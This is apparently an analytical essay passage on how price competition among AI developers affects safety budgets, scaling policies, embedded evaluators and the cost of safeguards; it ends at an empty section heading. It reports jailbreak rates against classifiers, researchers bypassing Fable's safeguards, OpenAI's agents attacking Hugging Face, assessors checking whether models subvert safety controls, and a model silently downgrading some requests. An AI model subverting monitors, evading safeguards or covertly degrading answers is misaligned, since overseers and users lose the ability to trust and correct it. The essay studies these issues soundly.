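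OpenAI told American senators that summer that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because in it OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but also said that many teams would contribute. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still literally keep its word. Outsiders won't know whether it did unless it publishes how much computing its safety work has used.

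Lack of money is a poor explanation for what happened. OpenAI was growing fast, had Microsoft's backing and kept buying more computing power. The team lost out to products and other research when the company allocated its chips. More revenue would not necessarily have changed that, and might have strengthened the product teams' case.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may only have been objecting to the phrase, since OpenAI named several teams doing such work in its answers to the Index. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks because it had concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own framework required a pause at that level. Fortune (2026)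 calls this OpenAI's first pause of this kind over safety.

OpenAI therefore acted on a commitment with a defined trigger, after delivering little on one with no agreed measure. But the pause came soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when public pressure was intense, so the commitment's wording may not have been the main reason for it.

### Safety budgets next to Anthropic's reserves

Lack of cash is clearly not Anthropic's problem, since it held roughly $250 billion after the November share sales. The table compares three hypothetical annual safety budgets with that sum and with the roughly $70 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy in the year to September 2027. In these budgets, each researcher is paid $1 million a year.

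| Invented safety budget | Annual cost | Share of the year's computing bill | Share of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers, each using $1 million of computing | $0.4 billion | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 researchers, each using $4 million of computing | $5 billion | 7% | 2% |
| 1,000 researchers and a fifth of all computing | $15 billion | 21% | 6% |

The middle budget would pay for a staff about a fifth the size of Anthropic's current one, and it is less than the $6.5 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 on computing not used to serve customers. A frontier developer can therefore easily afford the salaries for even a very large safety programme. The programme becomes expensive only if safety needs a fixed share of all computing, as OpenAI's promise seemed to imply.

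Reserves also protect safety research from a bad year. In the earlier case where prices fall by another 20 percent and usage stops growing, Anthropic would lose about $29 billion a year. If that loss included $5 billion of safety research, reserves of $250 billion would last about 8.6 years. Cancelling all the safety research would extend that to 10.4 years. Actual costs rise steeply after 2027, so the money would run out sooner in both cases, but the saving would still be small next to the cost of computing. A company that cut safety research in a price war would therefore gain little time, though it might do so anyway if investors wanted to see costs fall quickly.

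But the reserves come from investors who expect a return. In the version of the offering proposed on November 17, Anthropic itself was selling 97 percent of the shares, so nearly all the money would go to the business rather than to earlier backers. Anthropic's legal form allows it to spend some of the new investors' money on research that earns nothing, but it could not have raised so much on a plan to do only that.

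### Money that doesn't come from customers

Some funding for safety research comes from gifts and taxes. One of the larger pools is the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to it in February 2026, according to Business Today (2026). That is less than two hours of OpenAI's 2025 costs and roughly a fifth of the fund, which *OpenAI Strengthening Global AI Safety Infrastructure* (2026) puts at more than £27 million (about $36 million).

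The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more. OpenAI's survey answers in the Index describe an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months, about 24 times what it gave away in 2025. Unlike the computing pledge, this one has a sum and a date, but no stated share for resilience. If a quarter of the first $1 billion went to resilience, that would be about seven times the Alignment Project's entire fund.

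Anthropic's founders and staff are another source of money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. The company's third-quarter charge for matching staff donations was $2.0 billion, about 55 times the Alignment Project's fund. But donors choose the causes, and some will prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety.

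| Source of money | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from Anthropic's operations, first nine months of 2026 | $6.6 billion | Sales now |
| Anthropic's share sales, November 2026 | About $118 billion | Investors who expect sales |
| Safe Superintelligence's funding to date | About $7 billion | Investors who expect sales later |
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge for the year to March 2027 | At least $1 billion | Mainly the value of OpenAI's shares |
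| Anthropic's donation matching, third quarter of 2026 | $2.0 billion | The value of Anthropic's shares |
| Alignment Project | About $36 million | Government, donors and AI companies |

Most of the money for the gifts on this list ultimately comes from AI companies' commercial success. A foundation that holds OpenAI shares, or an engineer who gives away Anthropic shares, has more to give when investors expect the company to sell a lot of tokens. This supports the claim that commercial success can pay for safety research, in a way that premise 2 leaves out. But a price war could shrink charitable funding and the companies' own surplus at the same time. It wouldn't reduce the money a charity has already raised by selling shares, which is a reason for donors to give early.

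Some kinds of research need little money. Chen and colleagues' main experiment cost under $10,000 in API fees for all ten failures, leaving out chips and staff. On that basis, the $36 million in the Alignment Project would pay for it more than 3,600 times. The same $36 million would not pay to keep a model at the frontier for one day at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on computing, about $107 million a day.

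### Safe Superintelligence as a test

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence about a month after leaving OpenAI. The company has no products, so its researchers don't have to compete with customers for chips, which is the conflict that defeated the Superalignment team. If it worked, it would show that a developer can do safety research at the frontier without selling anything.

Safe Superintelligence has so far shown that investors will fund a few years of work without sales. If Globes' estimate of $7 billion is right, the company could employ several hundred researchers for years, each with a modest amount of computing. But the same sum would cover only about nine weeks of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate. To stay at the frontier without sales, Safe Superintelligence would have to be many times more efficient than its rivals or keep raising much larger sums from investors.

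Outsiders can't yet judge how much safety research Safe Superintelligence's money has bought. The Index concentrates on developers that have released highly capable models, so it doesn't grade the company. Safe Superintelligence also hasn't faced much commercial pressure, so it can't show that safety work continues under that pressure. Globes reported in August that there was pressure for a product, which suggests that the company's investors won't wait indefinitely, and a company with no revenue has fewer other sources of money when investors lose patience.

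### People, chips and the backing of managers

Research needs several things at once, and more of one doesn't help if another is missing. Suppose a team has 25 researchers who each need 100 chips to work at full speed, but the company gives the team only 500 chips. That is enough for five researchers, so doubling the team's salary budget would achieve almost nothing.

Large developers have plenty of money but are short of experienced people. Outbidding a rival for a well-known researcher mostly moves that person from one laboratory to another. Safety research gains only if the new employer offers better conditions or more computing power. This was a real advantage of having a safety-focused developer that OpenAI's researchers could move to after 2024.

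For researchers outside the developers, money looks like the tighter limit. OpenAI offered $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per application. Many of the proposals were probably weak, and the subject is not closely related to catastrophic risk, but with a larger fund OpenAI could very likely have found more proposals worth supporting.

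AI agents could change whether people or money limits safety research. If agents can do much of the work, a laboratory needs fewer experienced people and more chips, which revenue can buy. The amended prospectus says that AI may soon drive as much progress at Anthropic in one year as would take two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The company is still assessing the data and has not determined that any existing model has reached that point. Alignment and evaluation might then fail to keep up. In that case, the third budget in the table, with a fifth of all computing, becomes easier to justify, and the argument for frontier revenue gets stronger. But this depends on agents being able to do research that lacks clear right answers, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

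Using computing for safety research also has an opportunity cost, which budgets don't show. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. When customers want more than the company can supply, as they did in the spring, each dollar of computing spent on safety experiments could cost it several dollars in lost sales. A high margin gives a developer more money for safety research but also a stronger reason to use its chips for other things.

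Price cuts have the opposite effect. If prices halved and serving costs stayed the same, the lost sales would fall to about $3.40 per dollar of computing. If demand then fell short of the capacity in Anthropic's long contracts, some chips would stand idle, and safety researchers could use them for little more than the cost of electricity. A price war might therefore leave a developer with less cash but more spare computing. Whether safety teams got the spare chips would depend on who else in the company wanted them, and training the next model can use almost any amount of computing.

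Managers settle that kind of contest, and the outcome can depend heavily on one of them. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the Superalignment team with enough standing to win arguments over computing. Most said the team's problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One disagreed and said the shortage of computing had existed from the start.

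Anthropic has more formal protection than OpenAI had, but its trust does not set research budgets. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. The founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them. For now, the size of Anthropic's safety budget depends mainly on what its seven founders want.

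## Whether influence over industry norms depends on a lead

A developer that spends little of its surplus on safety research could still reduce the overall danger by changing how its rivals behave. This is premise 3, and price competition threatens it mainly if influence depends on being ahead. When rivals catch up within weeks, a company that needs a lead to have influence will soon lose it. If being near the frontier is enough, the company can keep its influence with the second- or third-best model, and if expertise is enough, it doesn't have to sell models.

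Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. In a footnote to his November essay, he writes that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, but less powerfully.

### How a safety practice spreads

Rivals can copy a practice, customers can demand it, lawmakers can require it, and staff can take it with them to other companies.

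Whether rivals copy a developer's practices seems to depend more on whether it is near the frontier than on whether it leads. Companies watch everyone they compete with for contracts and researchers, including those slightly behind them. Technical methods can spread even from developers further back, since a published way of training a safer model is useful whoever wrote it. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue. The opposite is at least as plausible, because a company that is losing recruits to Anthropic has more reason to match whatever attracts them.

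Amodei's account, in which recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, requires that many researchers want to work there, and a lead helps attract them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they hardly care about, which would mislead rivals about what matters in recruiting.

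Staff can also put pressure on their own employers, whether or not their company is ahead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

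Customers are probably the weakest channel. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win business from big companies, but buyers mostly reward safety that protects them. There is little sign that any of them asked for the practices discussed below. A capability lead can even weaken this channel, because a customer that needs the best model has to accept its developer's practices. If customers cared enough about safety, commoditization would give them more influence over it, because they could choose among near-identical models based on how the developers behave.

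Lawmakers can get expert advice from people with nothing to sell, but a commercial developer can also show that a rule is workable by already following it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies like those several companies had already adopted voluntarily. According to Lawfare, Amodei praises both laws for sparing smaller companies, since their provisions depend on a company having annual revenue of $500 million or more, but startups dispute that this frees them from extra compliance work. A company has to build frontier models to show that a rule is workable, but its models don't have to be the best.

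### The scaling policies of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a policy defines dangerous abilities, commits the developer to test for them as its models grow, and states which safeguards the developer must have before going further. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

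The table compares the original versions. "Effective computing" counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse, models acting autonomously | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, autonomy, automated AI research |
| How it grades them | Safety levels for whole models, based on those for biological laboratories | Four grades for each danger, from low to critical | Critical capability levels for each danger |
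| When it repeats tests | Every fourfold rise in effective computing | Every twofold rise | Every sixfold rise |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause scaling or delay release | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Draw up a response plan |

The three policies have so much in common that they were probably not invented independently. All three, for instance, tie testing to growth in effective compute, which is not an obvious choice for three companies to make separately. But Anthropic was only part of the common source. It was the first large developer to adopt the idea, and when it announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that sold no models and soon became METR, with originating the framework that inspired it.

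Governments were also pushing developers to publish safety policies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs, including how they would handle "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind released its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Dubach therefore warns that the policies may resemble one another because the companies faced similar regulatory pressure.

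That pressure explains the timing of Google DeepMind's framework better than Anthropic's example does, but it explains the timing of OpenAI's less completely. In its answer to the British request, OpenAI said it was writing a "risk-informed development policy" and explained why it preferred that name to "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI was clearly reacting to the idea Anthropic had just adopted, though it could have heard of it from ARC Evals. I think Anthropic's example made the other companies' policies come sooner, because a government can more easily ask every company for a policy when one of them already has one.

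Anthropic did not have the best model at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, was weaker. Anthropic did not claim to have pushed the frontier forward until it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, after OpenAI's framework had appeared. So in the best-known case of a safety practice spreading, OpenAI was ahead and still followed Anthropic within three months.

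More companies continued to adopt frontier safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) compares those of twelve. But companies can loosen a policy after adopting it, as Anthropic has since done with parts of its own.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Scaling policies mostly leave a developer to judge its own compliance. Amodei's September 2026 proposal would place outsiders inside the company to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. On September 12 he committed Anthropic to the idea and called on governments to make other frontier developers match it. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

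Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a developer they evaluate. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

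METR reported its first results under these terms in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The lack of a veto let METR publish that disagreement.

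Readers could not check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. An outside evaluator can learn more from a developer with a large lead, but that developer also has more to lose if the evaluator publishes what it learns.

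OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safety controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
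| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

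Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. To him, Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

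### Did Anthropic's example cause it?

Before Amodei proposed anything, the July break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said developers might have to pace AI progress. He also told reporters in Washington that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense" (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for writing.

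The incident also supported the case for embedding evaluators in particular. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some evaluators had already been working towards closer access. Ten months before Amodei's essay, METR (2025) planned regular assessments, in partnership with developers, of the risk of losing control of AI. By early 2026 it was running a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

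Government pressure came on September 29, when AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. In November, OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat to a weaker commitment.

Anthropic's example best explains the promise Altman made on September 12. He made it within hours of Amodei's essay and adopted Amodei's standard of access, which was higher than anything OpenAI had offered METR in the pilot. The break-in two months earlier and the Accord 17 days later do not explain that timing. But Anthropic's example explains OpenAI's actual programme much less well, because once OpenAI had to hand over internal data, it settled on narrower terms that it could justify under the Accord.

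Anthropic had no clear lead in September 2026 either. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days before the essay and was about to overtake Anthropic in users' spending on OpenRouter. Being a close rival was evidently enough to get an answer from Altman.

Uncertainty about causes lowers the amount of acceleration that Anthropic's example could justify. Suppose that, after the break-in, OpenAI had a 70 percent chance of adopting some kind of evaluator programme by the end of 2026 without Anthropic's example, and a 95 percent chance with it. Anthropic can then be credited with (95 − 70)/95, or about 26 percent, of a programme that did appear. If such programmes cut the overall risk of catastrophe by 10 percent, Anthropic's share of the reduction is about 2.6 percent. By the break-even formula used earlier for the race, that would justify raising the risk through acceleration by at most about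 2.7 percent. If Anthropic received full credit, the limit would be 11 percent.

These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a dispute over who deserves credit affects the case for selling frontier models. The rivalry that spreads safety practices also speeds up development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly if the two companies had not competed.

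Dubach proposes comparing how fast rivals adopt safety practices with how fast they match capabilities, and judged in May that capabilities were spreading faster. OpenAI took three months to adopt a scaling policy, and Google DeepMind took eight. OpenAI took about two months to adopt a weaker form of embedded evaluators. Developers of closed models now match one another's models in weeks to a few months, so capabilities probably still spread faster, though the difference is smaller than critics of the race to the top might expect.

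### Practices that stayed with one company

Rivals have been less willing to copy practices that would lose them customers. When Anthropic kept its limits on military uses of Claude, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. In 2022, Anthropic decided to keep its first model for research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

Adopting a scaling policy required much less sacrifice in 2023, because no model was yet close to the more dangerous thresholds. An evaluator programme takes some staff time and risks embarrassment, but it doesn't lose the developer a contract to a competitor. So the two successful cases may be weak evidence of whether rivals would follow Anthropic in giving up a large sale.

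The practices also spread mainly among companies that compete for the same researchers and answer to the same governments. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which both hosted embedded evaluators, are American. This limit matters more as prices fall, since open-weight models, many of them Chinese, now handle most of the traffic on Vercel's gateway. A developer may influence every close rival and still have no effect on those models. Even an open-weight developer that accepted evaluators could not make every company running its model keep the safeguards.

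### Influence without a model to sell

METR has had at least as much influence on the two practices as any single developer, though it has no frontier model and therefore no lead. It supplied the idea of scaling policies and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office.

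But METR depends on developers for access, which they can refuse or limit. They can also remove the evidence that would persuade outsiders, as Anthropic did in November. METR had to wait for a developer to be the first to give it employee-like access, which suggests that a company near the frontier can contribute something that expertise can't. Any frontier developer could have been the first, including one without a safety mission, though it was Anthropic that did it.

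The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, even though neither institute could offer the companies a sale or a better model. The tests also depended on the companies' consent, but a government body can use what it learns to advise on new laws, which gives developers a reason to cooperate that a nonprofit can't offer.

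### Who should set the pace

Amodei's September essay discussed evaluators and also called for coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress. Gibson reports that Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

The idea of pacing predates Amodei's essay. Amodei and hundreds of his rivals' employees had signed the July statement. Days before the essay, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's leaders also called for limits in November.

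In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that a company leading the AI race should not set the pace for everyone else. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

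Karpf also thinks the comparison with banks fails, because bank supervisors have power only through the government that sends them. He predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. METR's finances give this prediction some support. In late 2025, METR said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. That would pay about twelve people at the $400,000 Karpf cites for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, before any other costs.

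Amodei's second essay answers part of this by proposing legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic could then not drop those commitments when they became inconvenient. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei adds that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect developers from lawsuits. A company seeking rules for its own convenience would usually want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

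Limiting the pace of AI development for every developer could preserve Anthropic's lead and the higher prices that lead allows it to charge, while limiting Anthropic alone would let rivals catch up. Amodei favours coordinated limits and export controls to slow Chinese developers. He writes that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

This is roughly what Karpf suspects, though it may also be the only kind of limit that a frontier developer would accept voluntarily. Under such a limit, customers would wait longer for better models and for the price cuts that follow when rivals catch up. Competitors that agree to slow down improving their products also risk breaking competition law, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for this reason.

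Legislation still leaves open who writes the limits. If Congress adopts the tests and thresholds that Anthropic already uses, its rivals will bear most of the cost of adjusting. Karpf would rather the industry not shape its own rules, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

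## What price pressure does to costly safety measures

A developer that adopts a safety measure its rivals won't copy takes on a burden they avoid. How badly price competition threatens the measure depends on whether it uses more computing, drives away customers or takes time. Some measures cost nothing on balance, because customers want the result.

| What the developer gives up | Example | Size of the cost |
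|---|---|---|
| Nothing on balance | Training models on human feedback | Probably negative, since it made chatbots worth paying for |
| Computing | Anthropic's classifiers against weapons-related requests | 23.7% extra in the 2025 version, about 1% in the 2026 version |
| Customers' work | Fable 5's switch to a weaker model on risky topics | Under 5% of sessions at launch |
| Time | Extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological weapons risk | Almost a week |
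| Time and sales | Keeping the first Mythos model off general sale | About two months |

### Safeguards that use computing

The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The refusal figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and represents about 19 extra refusals.

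*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that the 2026 version adds about 0.8 percent to the cost of running the model, or 3.5 percent of the extra computing the old system needed. The new version refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. It needs less computing because it works in two stages. A simple probe checks every exchange by reusing calculations the model made while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one serious weakness.

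Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The old classifiers would add about $570 million to a bill of that size, and the new ones about $24 million. A developer with an 85 percent gross margin could afford either. But if it cut its price by 60 percent and its serving costs stayed the same, the old classifiers would cost about 9 percent of its revenue and the new ones about 0.4 percent. Developers are therefore much more likely to keep the cheaper safeguards in a price war. Competition gives them a reason to fund research that lowers the cost of safeguards, though Anthropic published this work in January, months before the summer's price cuts.

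### Safeguards that turn away work

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker Claude model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

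Customers vary widely around this average. A law firm might never trigger the classifiers, but Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these interruptions by about 85 percent, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on it. These customers have the hard, valuable problems that might justify Fable's price.

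The safeguards also affect some ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the difference in safeguards affects performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In the earlier pricing model, the leader's best price and its revenue are both proportional to its lead, so a developer that gave up 5 points of a 10-point lead to safeguards would lose half of each.

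One of Fable's safeguards also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reports that the model silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, which users discovered in a 319-page safety document. After a backlash from AI researchers, Anthropic agreed to be more open about it. A hidden restriction may be harder for attackers to work around, but paying customers who don't know about it can't tell whether a worse answer comes from the model or the safeguard.

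Weak safeguards can also lead to lost sales. In June, the American government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nineteen days of Fable 5 sales are worth about $260 million at the estimated rate of about $5 billion a year given earlier, but many customers presumably used another Claude model in the meantime.

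Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from rivals, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order punished a breach that gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The company responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts routine coding more often. Fear of government action can therefore push a developer towards stricter safeguards even while price competition encourages looser ones.

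### Holding back the Mythos models

Engineering can't easily reduce the cost of delaying a release. In February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due out, Anthropic's safety staff worried that it might help someone make biological weapons. The testers offered to work through the night to stay on schedule. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Amodei told them to take longer, and after almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

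The Mythos models were a larger test. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made general release too dangerous without better safeguards. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5, with the new classifiers, and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for approved partners.

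This restriction probably cost Anthropic less than two months of ordinary sales. The approved partners were among those with the most to gain from the model, and they paid more than twice Fable 5's later price per token. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, so it could use chips that weren't running Mythos to serve customers of its other models. A developer with spare chips and falling prices would lose more by holding a model back.

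The delay gave defenders time to fix flaws and Anthropic time to build safeguards, but it could keep such abilities scarce only until another developer had them. By September, about five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling Astra, which it had judged before release to pose a critical cybersecurity risk. If followers catch up faster, each month of delay uses up a larger share of the time in which the leader can charge a premium, and it gives defenders less protection.

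Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 until its biology classifiers were more precise, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. It chose instead to release the model and accept that biologists would be frustrated, which let it sell to everyone else while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic has also loosened its restrictions on Mythos. By November, organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic cut the price of both models by 20 percent, to $8 for input and $40 for output.

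### Keeping Fable customers' data

The data rule that kept Retool from using Fable is the clearest case of a safeguard that lost business. Many large customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their requests or the models' answers. From June 9, Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even when customers bought them through cloud companies. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus discusses the resulting problems, and counts them among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

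Anthropic says it retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns may also look harmless one request at a time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers sometimes use login details stolen from a legitimate customer, which is hard to detect without a record of that customer's normal behaviour. Anthropic says it does not train models on the retained data.

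That explanation is convincing, since OpenAI independently described the same problem, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic itself had to hold the data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. The rule therefore also deprived Anthropic of an independent measure of how good its model was.

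Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that its data-logging rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it announced that it was testing a system to detect suspicious patterns while the data stayed on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form its staff could not read.

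By early September Anthropic had announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans it and sends any warnings to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for this. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable for their internal business with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed that temporary option after Fable 5.2 came out in November.

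CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents the change as a reversal after customers objected. OpenAI's announcement can't explain all of it, because Anthropic developed the replacement system with more than 100 customers, which would have taken longer than two weeks. OpenAI's offer more plausibly explains why Anthropic let customers stop retaining data before the replacement was ready.

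The final design may be better than the original rule, since Anthropic can monitor customers that would otherwise have refused to use Fable. But warnings go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. That works well when a thief is using a bank's account and the bank wants to know, but less well when the customer's own staff are responsible. Anthropic had called retention "essential" only weeks earlier, yet during the transition exempt customers have no stored record to search for slow attacks, although the classifiers still check each exchange.

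### A model of racing teams

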